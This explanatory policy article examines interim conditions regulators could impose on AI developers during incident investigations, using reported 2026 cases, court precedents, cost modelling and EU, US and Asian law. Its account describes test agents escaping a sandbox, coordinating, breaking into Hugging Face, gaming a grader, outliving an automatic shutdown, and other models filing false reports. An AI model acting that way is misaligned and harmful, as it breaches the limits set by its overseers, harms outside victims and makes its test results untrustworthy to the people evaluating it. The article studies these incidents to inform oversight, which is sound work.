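# Interim operating conditions for AI developers under incident investigation

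## Interim operating conditions and the incidents behind them

An interim operating condition is a limit or duty that a company must comply with to keep operating while someone investigates an incident it may have caused. Regulators of airlines, doctors and banks have used such conditions for decades. They are new in artificial intelligence (AI), and few laws deal with them. They became a practical question in July 2026, when AI systems being tested by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into another company's computers. The investigations took months, and OpenAI went on training and selling AI models in the meantime.

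### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The models ran as agents, meaning they could use software tools as well as write text. OpenAI had left off some of the safeguards in its public products to see what the models could do without them. The agents escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release, and the agents were largely trying to cheat on the test. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the law professor Oren Perez reports that about 1,200 agents were in the test and 700 took part in the attack.

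Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), an autonomous AI system had carried out the entire attack. The company did not yet know which model powered the system, but had called in outside forensic specialists and reported the matter to law enforcement.

OpenAI took four more days to recognise the attack as its own. By OpenAI's account, a security alert on 19 July pointed to unusual activity in its research network, staff connected that activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company disclosed its role publicly on 21 July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* instead states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. In both accounts, Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did, so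 an official who relied on OpenAI's alarms would have heard of it late.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several earlier signs. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI's security team repaired and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed. By 8 July agents were on the internet again.

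Several inquiries followed. OpenAI ran its own under its Safety and Security Committee, with the security company CrowdStrike checking its conclusions. OpenAI (2026) also announced a separate review of the agents' behaviour by two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research. In early August, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all material on the intrusion (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face*, 2026). This is an early example of an evidence hold, a duty to keep logs, model versions and records unchanged for an inquiry. Senator Josh Hawley opened a Senate investigation with a letter dated 9 September (Reuters, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). In October, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sent subpoenas to OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, two weeks after confirming its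 probe (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had published. An OpenAI spokesman said the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports. His claim has some support, since Google, Anthropic and Meta also confirmed in September that models had escaped their test environments, according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). But the best-known cases were OpenAI's, including an agent's entry into an Australian Medicare statistics portal. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that the figure of 80 does not mean 80 successful attacks,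 and that no court has tested the allegations.

So far as the public record shows, none of these bodies set the terms on which OpenAI could operate while they worked. OpenAI set its own terms and could drop them at any time.

### What separates an interim condition from other measures

An interim condition is based on the risk that an incident will happen again before its cause is known, because the inquiry's findings are not yet available. It is not a penalty, and it ends or changes when the inquiry ends.

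A fine, by contrast, punishes a proven breach. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it can prove at trial, which may be years away. A recall takes back a product that its maker or a regulator has concluded is defective. A licence is permission a company needs before it starts, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The United States has no licence for AI models, and as Perez notes, President Trump's executive order of June 2026 expressly declines to authorise one. An American official therefore cannot attach conditions to an AI developer's licence the way an aviation regulator can attach them to an airline's certificate.

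Final remedies are the easiest to confuse with interim conditions, because the wording can be identical. Suppose a court orders OpenAI to run human-supervised monitoring on every hacking test. If it does so after judgment, as part of the injunction California has asked for, the order is a final remedy and may last indefinitely. If a court or regulator imposes the same duty in the first month, to reduce the danger until the facts are established, it is an interim condition and somebody must revisit it.

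### Four answers after an incident

Whoever decides can choose a full stop, a partial stop, continued operation under conditions, or no change, and the choice can vary within a company. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI chose all four at once for different parts of its work.

OpenAI fully stopped using the research model behind most of the attack, which staff deactivated, encrypted and closed to researchers. (The US government had forced a full stop on different grounds in June, when an export-control directive led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models from everyone.) OpenAI partly stopped training, putting its largest planned run on hold while smaller ones continued. Other work went ahead on conditions. When any model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident, uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward),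 OpenAI now requires monitoring software to read its written reasoning.

Customers saw no change. OpenAI later defended that choice by reporting that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it reran the hacking test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. OpenAI made this comparison itself, after the decision.

Most reported cases of AI harm seem to involve no stop of any kind. Perez had two language models from different laboratories sort some 1,400 cases, and about 80 percent of the 1,213 he kept involved no stop. The figure is rough because the models did the sorting, and some of the cases without a stop may not have needed one.

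### The five parts of a condition

A workable interim condition needs a trigger, a scope, a duration, a means of verification and an exit criterion. An official might write on the first afternoon, "no internet access for this model until an outside review reports", but that condition is weak on all five. No statute lists these parts; they are inferred from what goes wrong when one is missing. Perez's survey of forty legal and policy instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam gives the list some support. He found binding stopping requirements in only seven, and none gave a complete account of what a developer must preserve or when it may resume.

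The trigger is the event or evidence that brings the condition into force. The draft doesn't specify one, so it is unclear whether the condition applies after a confirmed break-in or at the first suspicion. OpenAI's experience supports an early trigger. One of its teams had seen forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what the earlier sightings meant. The company has since told staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

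The scope of a condition is which models, copies and activities it covers. "This model" is too narrow for the July incident, because agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. "No internet access" is worse, because the draft would have repeated a rule that had just failed. The test environment already had no direct internet connection, and the agents got out by an indirect route.

The draft keeps the conditions in force until a review reports, but it is unclear which review. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, 36 days after it admitted its part. Just over four months after the attack, California was still complaining that the company had answered its subpoenas with little beyond public material. A condition tied to the slowest inquiry could last for years, and one tied to the developer's own inquiry gives the developer a reason to finish early. A fixed end date, with power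 to renew, would avoid both problems.

Verification lets outsiders check whether a developer is complying. To verify a ban on internet access, an independent evaluator needs network logs it can read without asking the developer. Internal monitoring is not enough if the company can decide where it runs. In July, OpenAI had software for reading its models' reasoning, but it did not run on the tests that led to the attack. The company estimates that the software's current version would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

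The exit criterion is the test that a developer must pass before the condition lifts. The draft has no such criterion, because it lifts the ban when a report arrives, even if the report is damning. OpenAI's restart in early July shows what happens without a real criterion. Its tests resumed once the security team had fixed the faults it knew of, and the agents found others.

With all five parts in place, the condition might read:

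> If an agent running on model M connects to an outside system without permission, the developer must not run M, or any model it has made from M, anywhere with a direct or indirect route to the internet. The ban lasts 60 days and the regulator may renew it. An independent evaluator inspects the network logs each week. The ban ends early if the evaluator reports that the developer has closed the routes the agent used and that M did not try to leave its environment in any of an agreed number of new trials.

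The 60 days is arbitrary. A regulator would also have to settle how many trials are enough, and who pays for them.

### What is different about software

Conditions of this kind grew up around aircraft, clinics and banks. Five properties of AI models change how they work.

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but they refused to process the attackers' commands, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, whose weights are public, on its own servers. An order to GLM-5.2's developer could not have shut down that copy. OpenAI could quarantine its research model because it had never released the weights.

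A developer can also change a model remotely in minutes, whereas an airline has to send a mechanic to each aircraft. This makes narrow conditions easy to impose, but the change is not always that fast. Fladgate reports that on 20 September an automatic shutdown failed at OpenAI, and a model that had got past its limits ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it manually. Because changes can be so quick, a developer can loosen a limit quietly or overwrite the version that misbehaved, which is one reason for an evidence hold.

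Every copy of a model has the same faults, so it makes little sense to suspend one customer's copy and leave the others running, though it can be sensible to ground one worn aircraft while the rest of the fleet flies. These faults are tendencies, however, and not every copy acts on them. In the July test, hundreds of agents never joined the attack, and some wrote in their reasoning that it was unethical. Good behavior by a few copies is therefore weak evidence about the model.

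Other firms, known as deployers, build their services on models they do not control. Cursor, a coding tool that its owner SpaceX has since renamed Grok Build, runs partly on OpenAI's models. In August OpenAI gave notice that it would cut the tool off on 12 November, but it then extended the deadline and in December agreed to continue access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. In that dispute over contract terms, Cursor had more than two months to prepare, whereas a full stop after an incident might give a deployer no notice.

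Finally, nobody can fully predict a model's behaviour from its code. In July, many of the agents kept attacking Hugging Face after they had the answer to their test, because they had inferred from a public paper that the grading software would require further proof. OpenAI's version of that software never checked for it. An engineer could not have predicted the agents' behaviour by reading the weights. Investigators and evaluators therefore have to rely on logs and trials, but trials can mislead them, because OpenAI found that its agents reasoned about how their tests worked in order to score well. A model that can do that might behave well during an exit trial and misbehave once the ban is lifted.

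## Deciding between a full stop, conditions and no change

The decision-maker has to choose among these options before anyone knows why the incident happened. Courts and competition regulators have the same difficulty, because a dispute can take years to settle and the damage may come sooner. American and European law each have a test for when they may act before the dispute is settled. Neither test comes from safety regulation, but both show what a decision-maker has to prove and how strong the proof must be.

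### The American and European tests

A US federal judge who is asked to restrain a defendant before trial applies a four-factor test, which the Supreme Court stated in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). The plaintiff must show that they are likely to win the case, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours them, and that the order is in the public interest. Harm is irreparable if money paid later cannot make up for it.

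In *Winter*, environmental groups sued to limit the US Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California. They argued that the sonar injured whales and dolphins and that the Navy should have prepared a full study of its effects. The trial judge first banned sonar from the exercises. An appeals court found the ban too broad, and the judge replaced it with six conditions. The Navy challenged two of them, which required it to switch off the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards (the Navy's own rule was 200) and to reduce power in certain water conditions. The Supreme Court threw out both, mainly because it found that the public interest in realistic training outweighed the harm to the animals.

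The lower courts had required only a "possibility" of irreparable harm, but the Supreme Court held that the harm must be likely. This is a demanding standard for AI incidents, because anyone asking a federal judge to restrain OpenAI in August 2026 would have had to show that another break-in was likely, not just possible. The Court did note that the Navy, which had trained in those waters for 40 years, was not starting "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects on the environment". A lawyer acting against an AI developer would quote that remark, because AI agents have no such record, but it is unclear how much weight a judge would give it. In her dissent, Justice Ginsburg preferred a sliding scale that lets a very strong legal case make up for weaker proof of harm.

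The closest European equivalent is in competition law. Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003 (reproduced in European Commission, 2024) lets the Commission order interim measures when a company appears at first sight to have broken competition law and there is an urgent "risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition". The order lasts for a fixed period, which the Commission can renew.

The Commission has seldom imposed interim measures. An OECD paper counts eight such decisions before the regulation. In 2001 the parties in a case about the data company IMS Health got the Commission's order suspended, and the Commission then had to withdraw it, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Revives "Interim Measures" in Antitrust Investigations* (2019). Slides from the College of Europe show that the Commission did not try again until October 2019, when it imposed measures on the chipmaker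 Broadcom.

The European Commission's second order under the regulation concerned Meta, which owns WhatsApp. Meta had banned rival AI assistants from the app in October 2025 and then readmitted them for a fee. The Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) treats the fee as equivalent to the ban in practice. On 9 June 2026 the Commission gave Meta five working days to restore free access or face fines of up to 10% of annual turnover. The order lasts up to three years, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Meta said it would appeal. The Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026) reports Meta's complaint that other European companies would subsidise free access for OpenAI and some of the world's largest firms.

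The Commission issued this order six months after opening its investigation. That is quick by its standards, since its infringement investigations last almost four years on average (Kirkwood, 2026, *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU's Competition Law*). Six months would be far too slow for an AI incident, where the developer's own inquiry might be over in six weeks.

| | US preliminary injunction | EU interim measures |
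|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A judge, at a party's request | The European Commission, on its own initiative |
| Breach of law | The applicant is likely to win at trial | The company appears at first sight to have broken competition law |
| Harm | Irreparable harm is likely | There is an urgent risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition |
| Cost of the order | The judge weighs hardship and the public interest as separate factors | Article 8 has no separate step, though EU measures must be proportionate |
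| Duration | Usually until judgment | A fixed period, which the Commission can renew |

Both tests require some evidence that the company broke the law, so they do not fit an incident in which an AI system did something dangerous that no statute forbids. The European test is even narrower because it protects competition. The Commission could not use Article 8 to quarantine a model that attacks other companies' computers.

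### A worked example

The tests do not determine how strict an order should be. One way to choose is to compare the average loss expected from a full stop, conditions and no change. The figures in this example are illustrative.

Suppose an inquiry will take ten weeks. If nothing changes, there is a 1% chance each week that the incident will happen again. Conditions cut the chance to 0.2% a week and cost $5m in all. A full stop removes the risk and costs $60m, mostly in lost sales. The expected total cost of each option is its own cost plus the chance of a repeat during the inquiry multiplied by the loss a repeat would cause.

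Over ten weeks, the chance of at least one repeat is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, with no change, and 1 − 0.998¹⁰, or about 2%, under conditions. The totals are:

| Loss from a repeat | No change | Conditions | Full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500m | $48m | $15m | $60m |
| $10bn | $956m | $203m | $60m |

Conditions are the cheapest option for the smaller loss, and a full stop is the cheapest for the larger. The two cost the same at a loss of about $2.8bn, where the cost of conditions ($5m plus 1.98% of the loss) equals the $60m cost of a full stop. Conditions are worth their $5m, compared with no change, once the loss exceeds about $66m.

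The totals include everyone's costs, but a developer deciding for itself would count only its own. If it expects to pay a tenth of a $500m loss, because the victims can't recover the rest, no change would cost it about $4.8m and conditions about $6m. It would therefore change nothing, although conditions would save $33m overall. This is a reason not to leave the decision to the developer, even if it is honest and calculates correctly.

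The example also shows a problem with the American test. With no change, the chance of a repeat is less than one in ten, which few judges would call likely. A judge who applied *Winter* strictly might therefore refuse any order in the $10bn case, even though a full stop is almost $900m cheaper than doing nothing. The text of Article 8 requires only a risk, which suits rare but very large losses better, though according to the OECD paper, the older case law behind it required damage to be likely.

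### What breaks the sum

In the first week, nobody knows the probabilities. The $2.8bn threshold depends on conditions cutting the risk to 0.2% a week. If they cut it to 0.02%, a full stop is not worth its cost until the loss reaches about $27bn. If conditions don't reduce the risk at all, a full stop becomes the better choice at a loss of about $575m.

Waiting a few weeks won't establish the probability of a repeat. After ten weeks without one, the weekly risk could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 0.2% would take about 1,500 weeks without a repeat, or 29 years. Developers can run thousands of trials much faster, but a model may behave differently in a trial than in real use. An official is better off asking whether a repeat could plausibly cause losses above the threshold, which is often easier to answer than how probable a repeat is. An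 agent that can break into a hospital network probably could cause such losses, while one that can only deface web pages probably couldn't.

The sum also treats a 2% chance of losing $10bn as equivalent to a certain loss of $200m. This may be reasonable for a large insurer, but it is much less reasonable if people die or a model copies its own weights to a server that nobody can trace. Nobody can undo either harm, whereas an official can lift a stop the day the incident turns out to be harmless.

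But a stop can also do permanent damage. Customers who leave may not return, and a small company built on the model may go bankrupt. The European Commission based its case against Meta on this kind of harm, arguing that competition in a new market can disappear long before a final decision. Since the Broadcom case, it has considered gradual market changes as well as immediate threats, according to Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?*. A long full stop of a small AI developer could similarly entrench its larger rivals.

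One option is to stop everything briefly and then switch to conditions. If costs accrue evenly, one week of full stop followed by nine weeks of conditions would cost about $19m in the $500m case, $4.5m more than conditions from the start. The extra money buys a week to find out whether the loss is nearer $500m or $10bn.

Finally, a full stop may not remove all the risk. Perez points out that many parties share control of an agentic system, so stopping it at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. Other people may hold copies of the weights, or an agent may already have left software on someone else's computers. If a stop leaves a risk of 0.1% a week, the threshold roughly doubles, to $5.6bn. If it leaves 0.2%, the same risk as under conditions, a stop is never worth the extra cost.

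### The Gulf drilling moratorium

In 2010 the US government stopped new deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico after a single accident, and a judge blocked the order less than four weeks later. Federal rules allowed the government to suspend drilling that posed "a threat of serious, irreparable, or immediate harm or damage" without having to prove that any company had broken the law. Medical regulators can similarly suspend a doctor before they prove misconduct.

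The Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP, exploded on 20 April 2010, killing eleven workers and causing a vast oil spill. The President ordered a 30-day safety review. The review recommended a six-month halt to new deepwater wells, including 33 that already had permits, and the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the halt on 28 May.

Hornbeck Offshore Services, which runs supply ships for the rigs, sued on 7 June, and other service companies joined. On 22 June Judge Martin Feldman of the federal district court in New Orleans granted them a preliminary injunction in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al* (2010). He applied the same four factors as in *Winter*, this time to lift a restriction. For the first factor, the companies had to show that they would probably succeed in proving that the department had acted arbitrarily, for example by ignoring an obvious alternative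 or failing to explain its choice.

Feldman found that the review had analysed BP's rig but not the danger from the others, most of which had passed a government inspection since the explosion. Officials had not considered suspending individual rigs only until each one met the new safety rules, although the department's own regulations allowed partial suspensions. The review described the risks of drilling below 1,000 feet, but the order applied from 500 feet without explanation.

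The review's summary also gave the impression that seven engineers had endorsed its recommendations. Five of them and three other experts publicly disagreed with the blanket moratorium, which officials had added after the experts last saw the draft. Feldman called the result a "blanket, generic, indeed punitive, moratorium".

Feldman's criticism of the department's explanation is stronger than his assessment of the danger. Tests in the record showed that shear rams, the blades that should cut the pipe and seal a well in an emergency, had failed on three of six rigs. That is some evidence of a fault common to the industry, but he dismissed it because he could not see how it supported a limit of 500 feet. He did accept that a suspension based on a rational reading of the evidence could outweigh the companies' losses. The department might have done better by giving those test results as its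 reason and exempting rigs whose equipment passed.

On cost, the government argued that the moratorium affected only a small percentage of rigs. Feldman replied that the companies had already lost contracts, that more losses would follow, and that rigs would leave for other parts of the world. He treated these losses as irreparable because nobody could put a reliable price on them. He cited about 150,000 jobs directly related to offshore work and more than 11,875 employees at the companies that sued. These figures measure the size of the industry rather than the cost of the moratorium, which stopped new wells but did not cover existing production. The opinion therefore can't show whether the moratorium cost more than the spills it might have prevented.

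The government appealed, and the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, refused to reinstate the moratorium. Salazar had already said he would issue a new order with additional justification, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Grants Preliminary Injunction Blocking Deepwater Oil Drilling Moratorium* (2010). He did so on 12 July, less than three weeks after the injunction blocked the first order, and the government then argued that the dispute over that order was moot, as *The Gulf Deepwater Drilling Moratorium Litigation* recounts.

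In February 2011, Feldman's court held the department in contempt for the second ban, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Salazar* (2011). The Fifth Circuit disagreed in November 2012, holding that the second ban had not violated the injunction, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2012). Salazar had already lifted that ban in October 2010, so the companies' victory that June changed little, and the government's victory in 2012 came too late to matter.

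An official who stopped every large AI developer in July 2026 would have had to answer Feldman's objection, because the evidence then concerned only OpenAI. By September there was also evidence about Google, Anthropic and Meta, which had confirmed escapes of their own. The official would still have had to explain why a narrower order, such as a ban on hacking tests with the safeguards off, was not enough.

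### Arguments over stopping first

Defenders of the drilling moratorium said it was justified because the cause of the accident was still unknown. David Pettit, a lawyer for an environmental group that joined the case, argued in NRDC's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf* that resuming without knowing what had gone wrong would expose the Gulf to needless danger. In Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, the lawyer David Guest said that if a 747 crashed, it would be reasonable to ground the fleet until the government knew the cause. (Regulators did ground the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, after its second crash.) Feldman also compared rigs to aircraft, but to argue against the moratorium, asking whether all airplanes were a danger because one was.

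Who is right depends on how much the systems have in common. Guest's argument is strongest for copies of one AI model, which share its faults. It is weaker across companies, which train different models on different data. The escapes at four developers in 2026 suggest some shared weakness, but it may lie in how they build test environments, and stopping sales of their models would not fix that.

Evidence is thin after almost every incident, so the argument from ignorance, taken literally, would justify a full stop each time until the inquiry ended. It better supports a short stop, followed by a new decision once the first facts are known.

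The main objection to a full stop is that other people depend on the model. When Meta announced that it would exclude rival assistants from WhatsApp, OpenAI reported that 50 million people were using ChatGPT through the app, according to Kirkwood. An order against a popular model could cut off that many people in one afternoon, including some who use it for medical or security work. The American directive of June 2026 cut off people doing security work. Perez explains that Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers through a programme it ran with the government. The directive barred foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so the whole group lost access. Anthropic trained a filter against the known way around its safeguards and restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, 19 days after the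 directive.

Regulators can reduce this harm by giving notice or exempting critical users, but there may not be time for either in an emergency. The objection does not apply to stopping a model that has no customers, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

A full stop can also halt safety work. A ban on running the models at all would have prevented OpenAI from repeating its hacking test with ChatGPT's usual software in place. The order could exempt safety research, and Anthropic's filter shows that a developer can repair a model while its customers are locked out. Because the July attack began in a safety test, the exemption would have to specify which tests may run and in what kind of isolation.

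Stopping one developer leaves its rivals free to carry on. Anthropic made a version of this argument in June, when it objected that other public models had comparable abilities. If customers move to a rival with the same weakness, the stop hardly reduces the risk, and the $60m in the example buys very little. This is a stronger argument against stopping sales than against stopping internal work, because internal work such as hacking tests doesn't move to a competitor with the customers. The regulator also has a reason to ask the rivals whether they have seen the same problem.

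Developers may also stop reporting incidents if a report leads to a full stop. This is conjecture, but it matters because a victim may not know whose model attacked it, and Hugging Face did not. If OpenAI had faced an automatic full stop in July, it would have had a strong reason to delay its report or say nothing.

A regulator could base the choice of measure only on the danger, so that a developer gains nothing by staying silent if the facts come out. That works only if they are likely to come out. Where they aren't, it may be worth giving developers that report promptly a lighter starting point, such as conditions instead of a stop, and reserving the full stop for developers that conceal an incident or can't show that the danger is under control. Some models will then keep running in the first week that would have been switched off under a stricter rule.

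## Who can impose conditions on an AI developer

As of December 2026, AI laws in the European Union, Vietnam, South Korea and China let officials suspend or restrict an AI product in some circumstances. The United States, Britain and Australia have no such laws, although the four developers that confirmed escapes in 2026 are all American.

These laws mostly provide for suspension, withdrawal or recall. An official who wants a narrower condition, such as a ban on one kind of test, has to either rely on a general power to require corrective action or persuade the developer to accept the condition.

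| Place | Who can act | Trigger | Deadline | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI products | National market surveillance authorities | A risk to people, usually with a breach of the AI Act | The company gets at most 15 working days under Article 79 | Sale, and use through a recall |
| EU, general-purpose models | European Commission | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | None | Sale |
| Vietnam | State agencies | A serious incident | None | Sale and the running system |
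| South Korea, 2020 law | Head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | None | The running system |
| South Korea, 2026 law | Minister of Science and ICT | A breach found in an investigation | None | The service |
| China | Internet regulator and others | A serious breach, or a refusal to correct one | None | Services to the public |
| US, Britain, Australia | No official, under any law written for AI | | | |

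### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol. National market surveillance authorities, the kind of regulator that also checks toys and machinery, supervise AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that screens job applicants. When one company makes both a model and a product built on it, Article 75 puts the product under the Commission's AI Office too.

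Under Article 93(1), the Commission may ask a model's developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although this is legally a "request", Perez notes that the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 101*. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply before it imposes a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A developer willing to risk the fine could therefore keep selling for months after a request. Article 93 also does not specify how long a restriction lasts or what the developer must do to end it.

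The Commission has held these powers only since August 2026, and it cannot use them until August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission could not have quarantined the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. It could now restrict European sales of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved.

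Unlike EU competition law, the AI Act has no article on interim measures. The Commission's draft procedural rules for AI cases allowed them in urgent cases, according to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*. The final rules took effect on 10 August 2026. Their opening article, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, covers model evaluations and proceedings that may end in a fine. The summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* lists topics including access to models, the choice of outside experts and the developer's right to reply. Neither the opening article nor the summary mentions interim measures, so it is uncertain whether the Commission kept them. If it did, they would presumably apply only after it opened a case that could lead to a fine.

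A national authority acts under Article 79 when it has reason to think an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. It evaluates the system, and if it finds a breach of the Act, it orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall the product within 15 working days at most. If the company does not, the authority takes "provisional measures" itself, such as banning the product from the national market. These measures stand if neither the Commission nor another member state objects within three months, and the other member states must then restrict the product as well. Article 82 also lets the authority act against "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or built into medical devices, that endanger people even though they comply with the Act.

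These national powers are of limited use for now. In 2026 an EU law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Until then, on a plain reading, an authority using Article 79 must find a breach of some other rule, such as the ban on manipulative AI. Many agents may also fall outside the postponed duties. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt find in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that most agents count as AI systems but not necessarily as high-risk ones. They also warn that dividing enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office could delay intervention.

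Article 73's reporting deadlines also apply only to high-risk systems. A company must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 if someone has died, and within two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure or forms part of a widespread infringement. It must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could hamper the inquiry. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, which on paper makes this the fastest route in the Act. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report separately to the AI Office, and a voluntary code of practice sets similar deadlines for them.

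Once the high-risk duties apply, deployers, the companies that use a system, will be best placed to stop it while it is running. A deployer must suspend use if it has reason to think the system is dangerous, and the staff it assigns to oversee the system must have a stop button or something similar. Perez points out that no public authority may use that button. An authority can act on a running system only by ordering a recall, which the Act defines to include disabling a product already in use. He adds that the Act specifies who must notify whom but doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

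Under the General Data Protection Regulation, Europe's data-protection authorities can temporarily ban the processing of personal data, which can include training a model on text about identifiable people. This power is closer to an interim condition, but they can use it only when there is a data-protection problem, and an agent's break-in does not always create one.

### The American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws count it as an incident when a model deceives its developer to get around its controls and so materially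 raises the risk of catastrophe, except in tests designed to provoke that behaviour.

Neither law lets anyone restrict the model afterwards or tells the office receiving a report what to do with it. Perez's tables show that the only injunction available under SB 53 protects whistleblowers. California therefore had to ask a court to impose limits on OpenAI, and it sued four months after the attack. Illinois' SB 315 provides for reports or audits but also gives no official the power to halt a model.

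Only one of California's AI laws can force a company to stop using an AI system, and it concerns labelling. Under the AI Transparency Act, in effect since August 2026, a company that learns that a licensee has disabled the labels marking content as AI-made must revoke the licence within 96 hours. State and local lawyers can sue a licensee that keeps using the system. California's AI laws have no equivalent for an agent that breaks into another company.

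### Federal agencies and the White House

No federal AI law lets an agency halt a model. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an export-control measure, and the government has not published it. That month's executive order gives security tasks to five officials but puts none of them in charge, and it offers developers only a voluntary scheme for showing models to the government before release.

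The Federal Trade Commission, which subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. To restrict a company before its case is over, the agency must ask a federal judge for an order under section 13(b) of the FTC Act. That section is easier to satisfy than the *Winter* test in one respect, because it tells the judge to weigh the equities and the agency's chance of success but doesn't mention irreparable harm. The agency must still have reason to believe that the company is breaking the law or about to.

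The FTC's best-known AI orders show that American law allows direct action against a model, though only after the inquiry is over. In 2021 the FTC ordered Everalbum, a photo app, to delete face-recognition models built on pictures the company had used without proper consent. In 2024 a court order agreed to by the FTC and Rite Aid barred the pharmacy chain from using facial recognition in its shops for five years.

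On 4 October President Trump set up a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Anthropic had told the government that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website, none of which officials processed. It had also reported that a model sent police in Philadelphia a false report of a killing, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. The task force responded on 9 October that developers had a national security duty to report such incidents immediately and repair the damage, but the legal basis for this demand is unclear.

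UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* reports that the statement set out no way to check compliance and no penalty. The published accounts of the statement cite no statute. On 17 October Clayton was still describing mandatory reporting as something the task force was considering, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). This suggests the demand was political pressure and not yet a legal duty. By contrast, the Biden administration relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on national defence supplies, when it began requiring safety reports from some developers in 2024, as Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024) explains. That requirement covered only information, and it is unclear whether the same law would support an order to stop a model. Trump revoked Biden's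 underlying order in January 2025.

Officials can still use pressure to get developers to act. Clayton said that officials immediately told Anthropic to help the affected bodies patch their systems and to prevent a repeat, which was in effect an interim condition without a legal basis. Anthropic told the task force that the activity had stopped. In June, OpenAI had delayed its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest, although its agreements with the government were voluntary. Officials who rely on pressure do not have to prove anything to a judge, but the developer cannot appeal and nobody has to say when the condition ends. The task force must send the president its recommendations by 1 February 2027.

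### The AI Kill Switch bill

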